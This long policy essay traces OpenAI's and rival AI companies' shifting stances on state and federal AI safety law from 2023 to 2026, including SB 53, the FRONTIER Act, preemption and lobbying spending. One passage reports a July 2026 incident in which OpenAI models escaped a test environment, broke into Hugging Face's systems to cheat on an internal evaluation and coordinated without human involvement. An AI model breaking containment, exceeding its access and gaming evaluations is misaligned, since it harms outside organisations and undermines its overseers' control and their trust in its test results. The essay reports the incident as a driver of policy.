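CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff and equipment. OpenAI specified that CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments." The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could still release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could do so without penalty. By accepting compulsory evaluations, OpenAI went further than it had in 2025, but not as far as the licensing system Altman had requested in 2023.

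With the federal framework "in place," OpenAI wrote in the proposal, policymakers should "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." States could still regulate other subjects, including youth protection, electricity and the environment. In his newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described preemption as what Congress would give in exchange for the safety duties. He thought the deal could in principle be acceptable if the details were good.

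In July, OpenAI was still asking states to keep their laws narrow. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said state laws should share three elements: a published framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He accepted that the laws would differ, but he warned against "policy creep" and thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A state that followed this advice would have required little beyond what Illinois already did.

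### The requests of August and September 2026

Five weeks later, on August 21, OpenAI departed from that advice by asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI models under internal testing broke into another company's systems without triggering the law's disclosure rules. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web called OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law.

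None of the three state laws had this monitoring requirement, so California would have gone further than the others if its legislators had agreed. OpenAI was no longer putting uniformity among states ahead of closing a gap in one state's law. But it made the request in the last days of the legislative session, which left little time to act on it.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could create a "moat" for OpenAI by raising costs for smaller developers. SB 53's main duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the change would affect most start-ups only if California later lowered that threshold or applied the monitoring rule more widely. Kimura still thought the safeguards might be necessary.

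On September 9 OpenAI asked for binding national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that faster AI development demanded "more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He listed five parts of a federal framework, which the June blueprint describes in more detail:

- **Common testing and independent assessment.** CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, and outside organizations would audit developers and review their technical safeguards.
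- **Stronger cybersecurity.** Developers would have to protect unreleased models against both outside attackers and their own employees.
- **Clear rules for reporting incidents.** The June version covered released models. In September OpenAI also wanted developers to notify any organization whose systems a model had broken into during development or testing.
- **Greater national preparedness.** This part mostly concerns the government, which would invest in defenses against biological and cyber threats.
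- **Shared measures of recursive self-improvement**, meaning AI systems building ever more capable successors. Developers would give CAISI their own measurements, and outside assessors would check them.

The duties on companies would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. These duties would bind OpenAI immediately, unlike the licensing that Altman requested in 2023.

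OpenAI was also more supportive in September than in June of letting governments slow AI development. The June blueprint left decisions about release with developers and opposed giving CAISI a veto. In August, The Next Web reported that Lehane wanted a national law to include a way of pausing development. In September, OpenAI wanted shared standards for when development "should slow or stop."

The September post also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 concerns companies that make synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. OpenAI said it had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

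These endorsements are limited evidence of what OpenAI would do in a political fight. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, as Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported. OpenAI had endorsed the children's bill a little earlier, in an August 28 letter to Newsom (OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026)). Its support for audits in other states is more informative, because it praised the Illinois audit law a month before Pritzker signed it and supported audits in a bill still pending in Massachusetts.

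SB 813 also conflicts with the advice OpenAI gave in July, because it gives a state a role in choosing who is qualified to assess AI models. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI would prefer federal standards for these assessors, but wrote that California could help in the absence of federal action. He added that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place."

### The FRONTIER Act

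The main federal bill to combine these duties with preemption grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft with a three-year freeze on state laws that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, labor and civil society all opposed the draft. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

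OpenAI was more favorable. In July, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support. Later that month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The act sets three levels of duties, and each company must meet the duties of its own level and those of any lower levels.

| Level | Companies covered | Main duties |
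|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
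| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a federally licensed organization for ongoing assessment of its safety measures |

The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years but earned $100 million would fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, yet the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a framework and undergo audits. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

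Like the Illinois audit, the annual audit would only check whether a company followed its own framework, although federal officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. In the more demanding ongoing assessment of the very large developers, a licensed private organization would judge whether a company's safeguards reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This calls for difficult estimates, because an assessor might have to weigh a model's likely contribution to new medicines against a small chance that it would help someone cause a pandemic.

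The assessors could not stop a release themselves, but if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it if the danger remained. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. The bill would also shield licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, so the government's power to revoke their licenses would be the main check on careless work.

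Companies would have to report theft of a model, loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceived its developer to get around safeguards. They would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. SB 53's reporting duty generally depends on injury or damage, so it left out the kind of incident OpenAI cited in August.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new".

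States could keep laws that apply to everyone, laws protecting children, and rules for people and businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. Of the four California bills OpenAI endorsed, the children's bill would clearly survive, and the DNA bill probably would because it regulates companies that do not develop AI. SB 813 and AB 1405 are harder to classify because their rules fall mostly on auditors but could overlap with the federal licensing system.

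Timing was another problem. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, so if preemption took effect immediately, they could go up to a year without a comparable duty under state or federal law. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements praising the bill, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep the state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

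CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that Lehane supported parts of the bill, including the audits. It called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, which may be true of bills already before Congress. But the company had proposed such a mandate in June, and Altman had told senators in 2023 that independent experts should audit advanced models. Lehane's support for "parts" of the bill leaves unclear whether OpenAI accepted the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model.

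### Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Trahan's office quoted supporters from research institutes, advocacy groups and organizations that assess AI systems, but none from the frontier developers. Their absence is weak evidence that they opposed the bill, because the office compiled its list within a week of the bill's introduction, and OpenAI, which is not on it, backed parts of the bill in September.

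Since the moratorium fight of 2025, Anthropic had been willing to accept preemption of state AI laws in exchange for a federal transparency standard, so by 2026 it and OpenAI broadly agreed on a deal. Anthropic said it would oppose preemption until Congress offered enough in return, while OpenAI presented preemption as part of the framework it wanted.

The best evidence of Google's view is still its March 2025 request for preemption with only voluntary federal evaluations. In July 2026, Lehane praised a new paper on international AI standards by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But an interest in international standards is compatible with almost any view of state law.

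A Meta spokesman called SB 53 a positive step in September 2025, but the company's spending on state super PACs suggests it is warier of state AI laws than that comment implies. The two are not necessarily inconsistent, since a company might accept a law about publishing safety frameworks and still not want states to regulate further.

The main evidence of Microsoft's position is still its reported lobbying for the 2025 moratorium. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that compliance would expose its trade secrets. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the suit doesn't show that Musk had abandoned the view that led him to support SB 1047.

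| Company | State frontier safety laws | Binding federal safety duties | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported SB 53 after it became law; later supported audits in Illinois and stricter rules in California | Yes, from June 2026 | Yes, once federal duties are in place |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 before it passed | Yes, at least transparency duties | Only in return for stronger federal safeguards |
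| Google | Asked Congress to displace such laws in March 2025 | None proposed in March 2025 | Yes |
| Meta | Called SB 53 a positive step | None among its main requests in March 2025 | Yes, for laws that conflicted with its "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Microsoft | Reportedly opposed SB 1047 | Proposed licensing in 2023, but not among its main requests in 2025 | Reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium |
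| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | No clear position | No clear position |

### Whether OpenAI gave up preemption

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the September announcement as a reversal. That is a fair description of OpenAI's position on federal duties. In March 2025 the company had offered only a voluntary program, but by September 2026 it was asking Congress to require audits and incident reports.

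OpenAI did not withdraw its request for federal preemption in September. Its post that month never uses the word "preemption" and urges states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar," but only "until Congress acts." The post also refers readers to the June blueprint for the details of a federal law. In that blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks.

The scope of the request didn't change much either. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal already concerned state rules on frontier models, and the June blueprint covers roughly the same ground. OpenAI mainly changed what it would accept in exchange. It also wanted the federal duties in place first and was willing to support state laws while it waited, unlike in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047.

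How much OpenAI was offering is less certain. By July 2026, state laws already required it to publish a safety framework, report incidents and, from 2028, pay for a yearly audit in Illinois. A federal law with the same duties would add little to its compliance burden and would prevent states from demanding more. The compulsory CAISI evaluations and outside checks on self-improving AI go beyond the state laws, so OpenAI was conceding something. But because it already had to comply with three state laws, it would give up less by accepting a federal one than it would have in March 2025, when no such state law existed.

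Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained in *The Guardian* that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's published requests were narrower than overturning most state laws, but it had argued for preemption during the moratorium fight, and its president helped pay for a campaign with the same goal.

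In November 2026, Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act into a floor, which would give OpenAI the mandatory national requirements it had asked for but not the "single national framework" it had proposed in June. To support her version, OpenAI would have to give up ceiling preemption. If it opposed her version and still supported the July one, that would show that its support for federal duties depended at least partly on limiting the states.

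## Explanations for the companies' changes of position

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI asked for government licensing of AI, opposed a state safety law, offered the government a voluntary partnership and then called for mandatory rules. Critics, competitors and the companies themselves have explained shifts like these in five ways. The companies may have wanted regulation that would shut out competitors, or asked for regulation only while asking had few consequences for them. They may have wanted a single national rule all along. They may have adjusted to whoever held power, or changed their minds about risk or competition.

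No single explanation covers everything OpenAI did. Its record up to 2024 best fits the view that it asked for regulation while asking committed it to little, then stopped when a real bill appeared. It probably turned toward binding rules in 2026 for several reasons, including state laws that already bound it and a serious accident with its own models.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, so existing airlines faced no new competition from such carriers.

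A licensing agency for AI could have a similar effect. Every applicant would need lawyers, testers and secure data centers, which a company with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a new one. The agency would also need technical advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the industry. Officials who recognize that they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for help.

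From the start, critics accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. Gary Marcus warned of it at Altman's first Senate hearing in May 2023. In June, Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* compared some heads of AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, arguing that they would make more money if the government protected a few approved vendors from start-ups and open-source projects. That October, Meta's Yann LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Both men were also defending their own business interests, since Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Meta gave away its Llama models.

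If the companies wanted a barrier against competitors, we would expect them to have asked for rules that heavily burden small or open developers, and to have welcomed such rules when a legislature proposed them. Microsoft's 2023 plan comes closest to this pattern. It would have required licensed data centers, which Microsoft could supply, and would have nearly ended the open release of the most capable models.

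The charge that AI companies sought regulation to keep out competitors fits OpenAI less well. Altman asked Congress to spare start-ups and open-source projects. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which Meta feared would make it liable for downloaded copies of Llama. If OpenAI had wanted the state to hold back its largest open competitor, it would have had a good reason to support the bill. The voluntary partnership that OpenAI proposed in March 2025 would have created no barrier to competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. It also points out that capture need not be corrupt, since an official who hears mostly from a few companies may sincerely come to agree with them.

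The charge fits OpenAI better in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled that OpenAI had written of compliance costs in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." So OpenAI understood how regulation can protect a large company. A year later, after reporting that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," it asked California for more rules. If the law required Google and Anthropic to adopt similar safeguards, OpenAI would no longer be at a disadvantage for having them.

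That is a commercial motive, but it concerns other large developers more than start-ups, most of which SB 53 exempts. The motive would exist even if the safeguards were badly needed. In his September post, Lehane wrote that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents and should exempt small developers. His assurance has some value because a bill's thresholds will show whether the company meant it.

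Some critics object more broadly to the companies' role in designing regulation, whether or not the rules create barriers to entry. Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the largest companies have no need to capture the regulations because they created them. Noah (2026) supported regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* but warned against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology found a concrete case in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, under which the federal testing body, CAISI, would work with the firms it was measuring to develop the measures of dangerous abilities that are still missing. A company that helps design a test can steer it toward things its models already do well.

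The desire to write its own terms is a poor explanation of why OpenAI changed position, because a company with that aim could as easily ask for licenses as for a voluntary program. Microsoft's support in September 2023 for two senators' licensing outline also counts against this explanation, since Microsoft had not set those terms. The possibility that companies want to write their own terms is still a good reason to watch who drafts the rules.

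### Requests that cost little

A simpler possible explanation is that companies asked for regulation in 2023 because nobody was about to regulate them. Lovely made this argument about SB 1047 in *The Nation*, and at Altman's hearing Senator Blumenthal had described the same behavior in other industries. If so, companies would withdraw their support when a binding bill neared passage, whichever party held the White House. They would also withdraw it sooner for rules on products they already sell than for rules on products they have yet to build.

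OpenAI's record up to 2024 matches both predictions. The license Altman requested would have covered future systems, while OpenAI resisted the strictest European rules for GPT-3, which it was already selling. It then opposed SB 1047 about a week before the final votes. A company that sincerely wanted regulation but rejected a bill as bad would normally say what a good one looks like. Anthropic sent California a list of amendments, whereas OpenAI's letter proposed no better version of the tests or audits.

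Microsoft endorsed licensing when the proposal was still a senators' outline, far from a vote. A year later, when California was close to passing a milder law, The Markup listed Microsoft among the law's opponents. This also fits the explanation, although the evidence that Microsoft opposed the law is thin.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to dismiss as mere talk. It supported the Illinois audit requirement a month before the governor signed it, and those audits will cost it money from 2028. It also asked California to adopt a monitoring duty that no state had imposed. Yet it made several of its requests when legislators had little time left to act or had already voted, and state law already required much of what it wanted from Congress. The requests therefore exposed OpenAI to fewer new obligations than they might seem to, although it did not have to make them.

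### One national rule

The companies themselves say their positions changed little. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic had long held that "a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws." In August 2025 OpenAI asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race while state-by-state rules impeded California industry's work on transistors. By July 2026 Lehane was presenting even OpenAI's support for state laws as a route to a national standard. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, also found that the super PACs financed by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman consistently sought a single national framework.

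A company with this preference would resist state laws, or treat them as temporary, whatever they required, and would be willing to accept strict rules from Congress. OpenAI's record fits the first prediction fairly well. Altman asked for a federal agency in 2023. OpenAI told California to leave frontier safety to Washington in 2024, then asked for preemption in 2025 and again in June 2026.

The second condition was not met in 2025, when OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership instead of the licensing that Altman had requested. Both proposals were national, so a preference for national rules cannot explain why the new one was less strict. Most critics object to this loss of strictness.

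The evidence also does not support the word "always." The companies hardly mentioned state AI laws in 2023, and their silence then does not prove that their view is longstanding.

In 2026 OpenAI also put less weight on uniformity when it asked California for a monitoring duty that the other states lacked. The request is compatible with wanting one national rule eventually, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that differences among states were the company's main worry.

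Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that the constant across these positions was "who holds the pen." If so, OpenAI will work with any legislature that lets it help write the law. This would explain its dealings with both Sacramento and Washington but, like Carney's version of capture, not why the company wanted strict rules in some years and voluntary ones in others.

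### Adapting to whoever held power

Companies may simply ask each government for what it is likely to give. If so, their positions should change around elections. OpenAI went on a "lobbyist hiring spree after Trump's election," according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes how technology companies courted the new administration with hires and gifts.

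The companies also changed their language. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President Vance approvingly and did not mention human extinction. In May, Altman, who had called for licensing at an earlier hearing led by a Democrat, told a Republican chairman that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous."

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 before the 2024 election, so Trump's victory cannot explain their opposition to a binding state law. It can explain the companies' tone in 2025, and perhaps their confidence that Washington might override the states.

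OpenAI's September 2026 call for mandatory rules is another difficulty for this explanation. Republicans still controlled Washington, and Noah was attacking Trump that month for saying that AI needed no regulation. The call came eight weeks before the midterms, so it was not a response to their result.

The company may have been responding to public opinion. Its call followed months of public hostility to AI and its data centers. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites polls showing discontent across the political spectrum. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safeguards, as saying that companies were spending record amounts because "the American people are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation." A company that expected a less friendly Congress and stricter state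 laws had a good reason to propose its own terms early.

The explanation that companies adapt to power is plausible for OpenAI in 2026. But if that includes adapting to voters, governors and politicians who may soon win office, almost any position would fit the explanation, so it can't be disproved.

### Changed beliefs about competition and risk

Executives also change their minds. Altman told senators in May 2025 that he had become more worried about excessive regulation as he learned how the world works. If new beliefs drove the companies' positions, each change should come after the event that supposedly caused it, and the policy the company then requested should match what executives learned from it.

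In spring 2025, companies cited the January release of DeepSeek's R1 model more than any other event. OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the companies' pleas for "regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation" as evidence that they directly tied domestic policy to rivalry with other countries.

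DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, too late to have caused the main change of position. OpenAI was already complaining about a patchwork of state laws in August 2024, and was no longer calling for AI licensing. R1 may have made OpenAI's leaders more anxious about China, but they already held their policy before they cited the model to defend it.

Anthropic drew a different lesson from the same model. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company wanted the government to test powerful models and tighten controls on chip exports. Since two competitors cited the same event in support of very different policies, the event probably did not determine either company's position.

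The accidents of 2026 are better evidence that the companies' beliefs changed. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later disclosed that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. In August, the company reported that its next model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

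OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring of models during development, and Congress to make developers notify any organization their models break into. Both requests closely match what went wrong in July. Lehane also gave "the recent jump in capabilities" as the reason OpenAI now backed some state bills it had not endorsed before.

However, OpenAI had already accepted binding federal duties before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), dated June 3, proposed a federal framework that would build on an "emerging consensus" among state safety laws. The attack can explain the additions of August and September, but not the earlier acceptance of audits and incident reports. Rising capabilities in the spring might explain the earlier acceptance, as might the laws that two states had already passed and a third was about to pass.

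Reputation is another possible motive. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and a company in that position wants to look responsible after an accident. Actions that cost it money are therefore better evidence of real concern than blog posts. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and Euronews reported that it delayed the model's rollout over cybersecurity concerns. It may also have had commercial reasons for the delay.

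### Anthropic and the charge of fear-mongering

These explanations are all about "the companies," but several companies did not reverse their positions. Andreessen Horowitz opposed regulating AI development throughout. Meta never asked for licensing. Google preferred regulation by existing agencies in 2023 and later added a request for preemption. POGO and Stan both note that companies disagree about regulation.

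If a frontier developer's interests naturally led it from asking for regulation to blocking it, Anthropic should have followed OpenAI. Anthropic is the most useful test of this explanation because its business resembles OpenAI's. Both companies sell access to large models and worry about Chinese competitors.

Anthropic partly changed its position, retreating from support for compulsory tests in 2023 to support for deterrence in 2024 and transparency rules in 2025. The first retreat came before Trump's election and, like OpenAI's, when a binding bill was near passage. But Anthropic then gave the amended SB 1047 qualified support, opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and endorsed SB 53 before the final votes.

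These positions drew criticism from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged people to acknowledge their fears of it. Sacks replied on X on October 14, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem."

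Clark found the attack "perplexing" and thought Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after the accusation, Amodei published a longer reply, which Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents as a direct response to Sacks.

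Amodei answered the accusation of regulatory capture mainly by pointing to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. He argued that selling advanced chips to China was a greater danger to American leadership than one state law for the largest companies. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

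The exemption is a strong answer, because a company trying to burden start-ups would be unlikely to propose exempting them. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies to start-ups that build products on Claude but not to those that train competing models, which would have to comply with SB 53 once their revenue passed the threshold. Anthropic already did most of what the law requires, so compliance probably cost it less than it would cost a newcomer, but the duties are light enough that this advantage is small.

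Sacks's claim about a "state regulatory frenzy" is much less plausible. Most state AI bills had nothing to do with frontier safety. Anthropic is known to have been involved only with the few that did, and it had helped weaken the most ambitious of them, SB 1047.

The word "fear-mongering" also implies that Anthropic exaggerates dangers it does not believe in. Sacks offered no evidence of that in his post, and employees of Anthropic's competitors, including some that opposed SB 1047, had publicly expressed similar fears.

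404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reasonably treated Amodei's reply as an effort to reassure the administration. Amodei praised Vance, cited a $200 million defense agreement and described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" on which the two sides had disagreed. He adapted his tone to those in power, but he did not withdraw Anthropic's support for SB 53 or apologize for opposing the moratorium.

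In 2026 the government excluded Anthropic from federal contracts, and the company sued. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's complaint, which alleges, among other things, that officials punished the company for lobbying, policy advocacy and speech about AI safety. The dispute also involved contract terms that Anthropic had refused to accept. Still, a company that mainly adapted to whoever held power would probably have avoided the dispute.

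The accusation of regulatory capture returned in September 2026, when Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers saw Anthropic's safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. Earle quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Lewis's reasoning can apply to any large company that supports regulation, and it would have applied equally to OpenAI and Google in 2024, when both opposed SB 1047.

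Anthropic's case therefore suggests that frontier developers' shared interests do not fully determine their political positions. Its leaders may worry more about catastrophe than OpenAI's do. The company also markets itself on safety and benefits when the law rewards safety. Its conduct so far is consistent with either explanation.

### Lobbying expenditure

OpenAI and Anthropic spent very little on federal lobbying in 2023. Anthropic spent $210,000 that year and just over $5.1 million from 2023 through 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. OpenAI's 2023 spending was roughly a quarter of a million dollars, calculated by subtracting its spending in the next two years from its three-year total. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence, gives that total as $5.01 million. The Brennan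 Center reports $1.8 million for 2024, and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* reports just under $3 million for 2025.

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying from January through March 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000. Larger technology companies still spent much more. The table combines annual figures from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Particle.news with quarterly figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 figure is an upper limit, inferred from the report in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

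| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $3 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Less than $3.6 million | $2 million |

Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

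These totals do not show which side a company was on. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, but the totals do not separate money spent seeking federal safety standards from money spent opposing them. They also include lobbying on issues other than AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the largest companies lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, so most of Meta's $26.3 million may have had nothing to do with state AI laws.

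Counting lobbyists instead of dollars has similar problems. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched federal disclosures for artificial intelligence, data centers and autonomous vehicles, and found 1,332 lobbyists working on these issues in 2022, 2,210 in 2023 and 3,570 in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. But a lobbyist who mentioned AI once that year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and the search misses filings that describe the same work in other words. Hospitals, banks and retailers also account for part of the increase.

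Tanglis and O'Grady's counts cannot establish their conclusion that the surge in lobbying "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Companies hire lobbyists when they expect a government to act, so the increase in 2023 may have been a response to official interest in AI. Anthropic also lobbied more over time while asking for a federal safety law, which Congress didn't pass either.

Published lobbying totals can differ even for the same companies and months. POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason is that some totals count the same money twice, because a company with its own lobbyists reports what it pays outside firms and those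 firms report it as income. Sources also differ on when Anthropic began lobbying, which Issue One dates to March 2024.

These disclosures leave out lobbying of state legislatures, where companies fought SB 1047, and public testimony such as Altman's in 2023. They also leave out election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. That is many times what OpenAI and Anthropic have ever spent on federal lobbying.

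### The explanations and the evidence

The explanations can overlap, and the one that fits best depends on the company and the year.

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies sought regulatory capture | Microsoft's 2023 plan favored large data centers; OpenAI asked in 2026 for costly rules it had begun to follow | Altman asked to spare start-ups in 2023; OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and proposed a voluntary program in 2025; Anthropic proposed SB 53's exemption | Microsoft in 2023, weakly |
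| They asked while it was cheap | OpenAI wanted licenses only for future models, then opposed SB 1047 when it neared passage | OpenAI backed the Illinois audits before they became law; Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes | OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 |
| They always wanted one national rule | OpenAI asked for federal rules in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Its requests went from licenses to a voluntary program to mandatory audits; in 2026 it asked California to go beyond other states | OpenAI's preference for Congress over the states, but not the strictness of its requests |
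| They adapted to whoever held power | OpenAI and Google echoed the Trump administration in March 2025 | Both opposed SB 1047 before the 2024 election; OpenAI called for mandatory rules under Trump, before the midterms | The tone of the 2025 submissions |
| Their beliefs changed | OpenAI's requests of August and September 2026 match the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI opposed state rules before DeepSeek's R1 and accepted federal duties before the attack | OpenAI's additional requests after July 2026 |

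## What the shift shows about the industry's part in 2023

Whatever their motives, the companies may have contributed a great deal or very little to governments' new attention to catastrophic AI risk in 2023. They could have started it, made it politically easy by not opposing it, steered it toward future models and voluntary commitments, or followed governments that were already acting. A company could have done several of these at once.

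The evidence best supports the claim that the companies made the change easier and influenced its content. Officials' accounts suggest that OpenAI's products did more than anyone's lobbying to get the US government's attention. In Britain, however, the prime minister cited the developers' warnings as a reason to act.

| Date in 2023 | Event | The companies' part |
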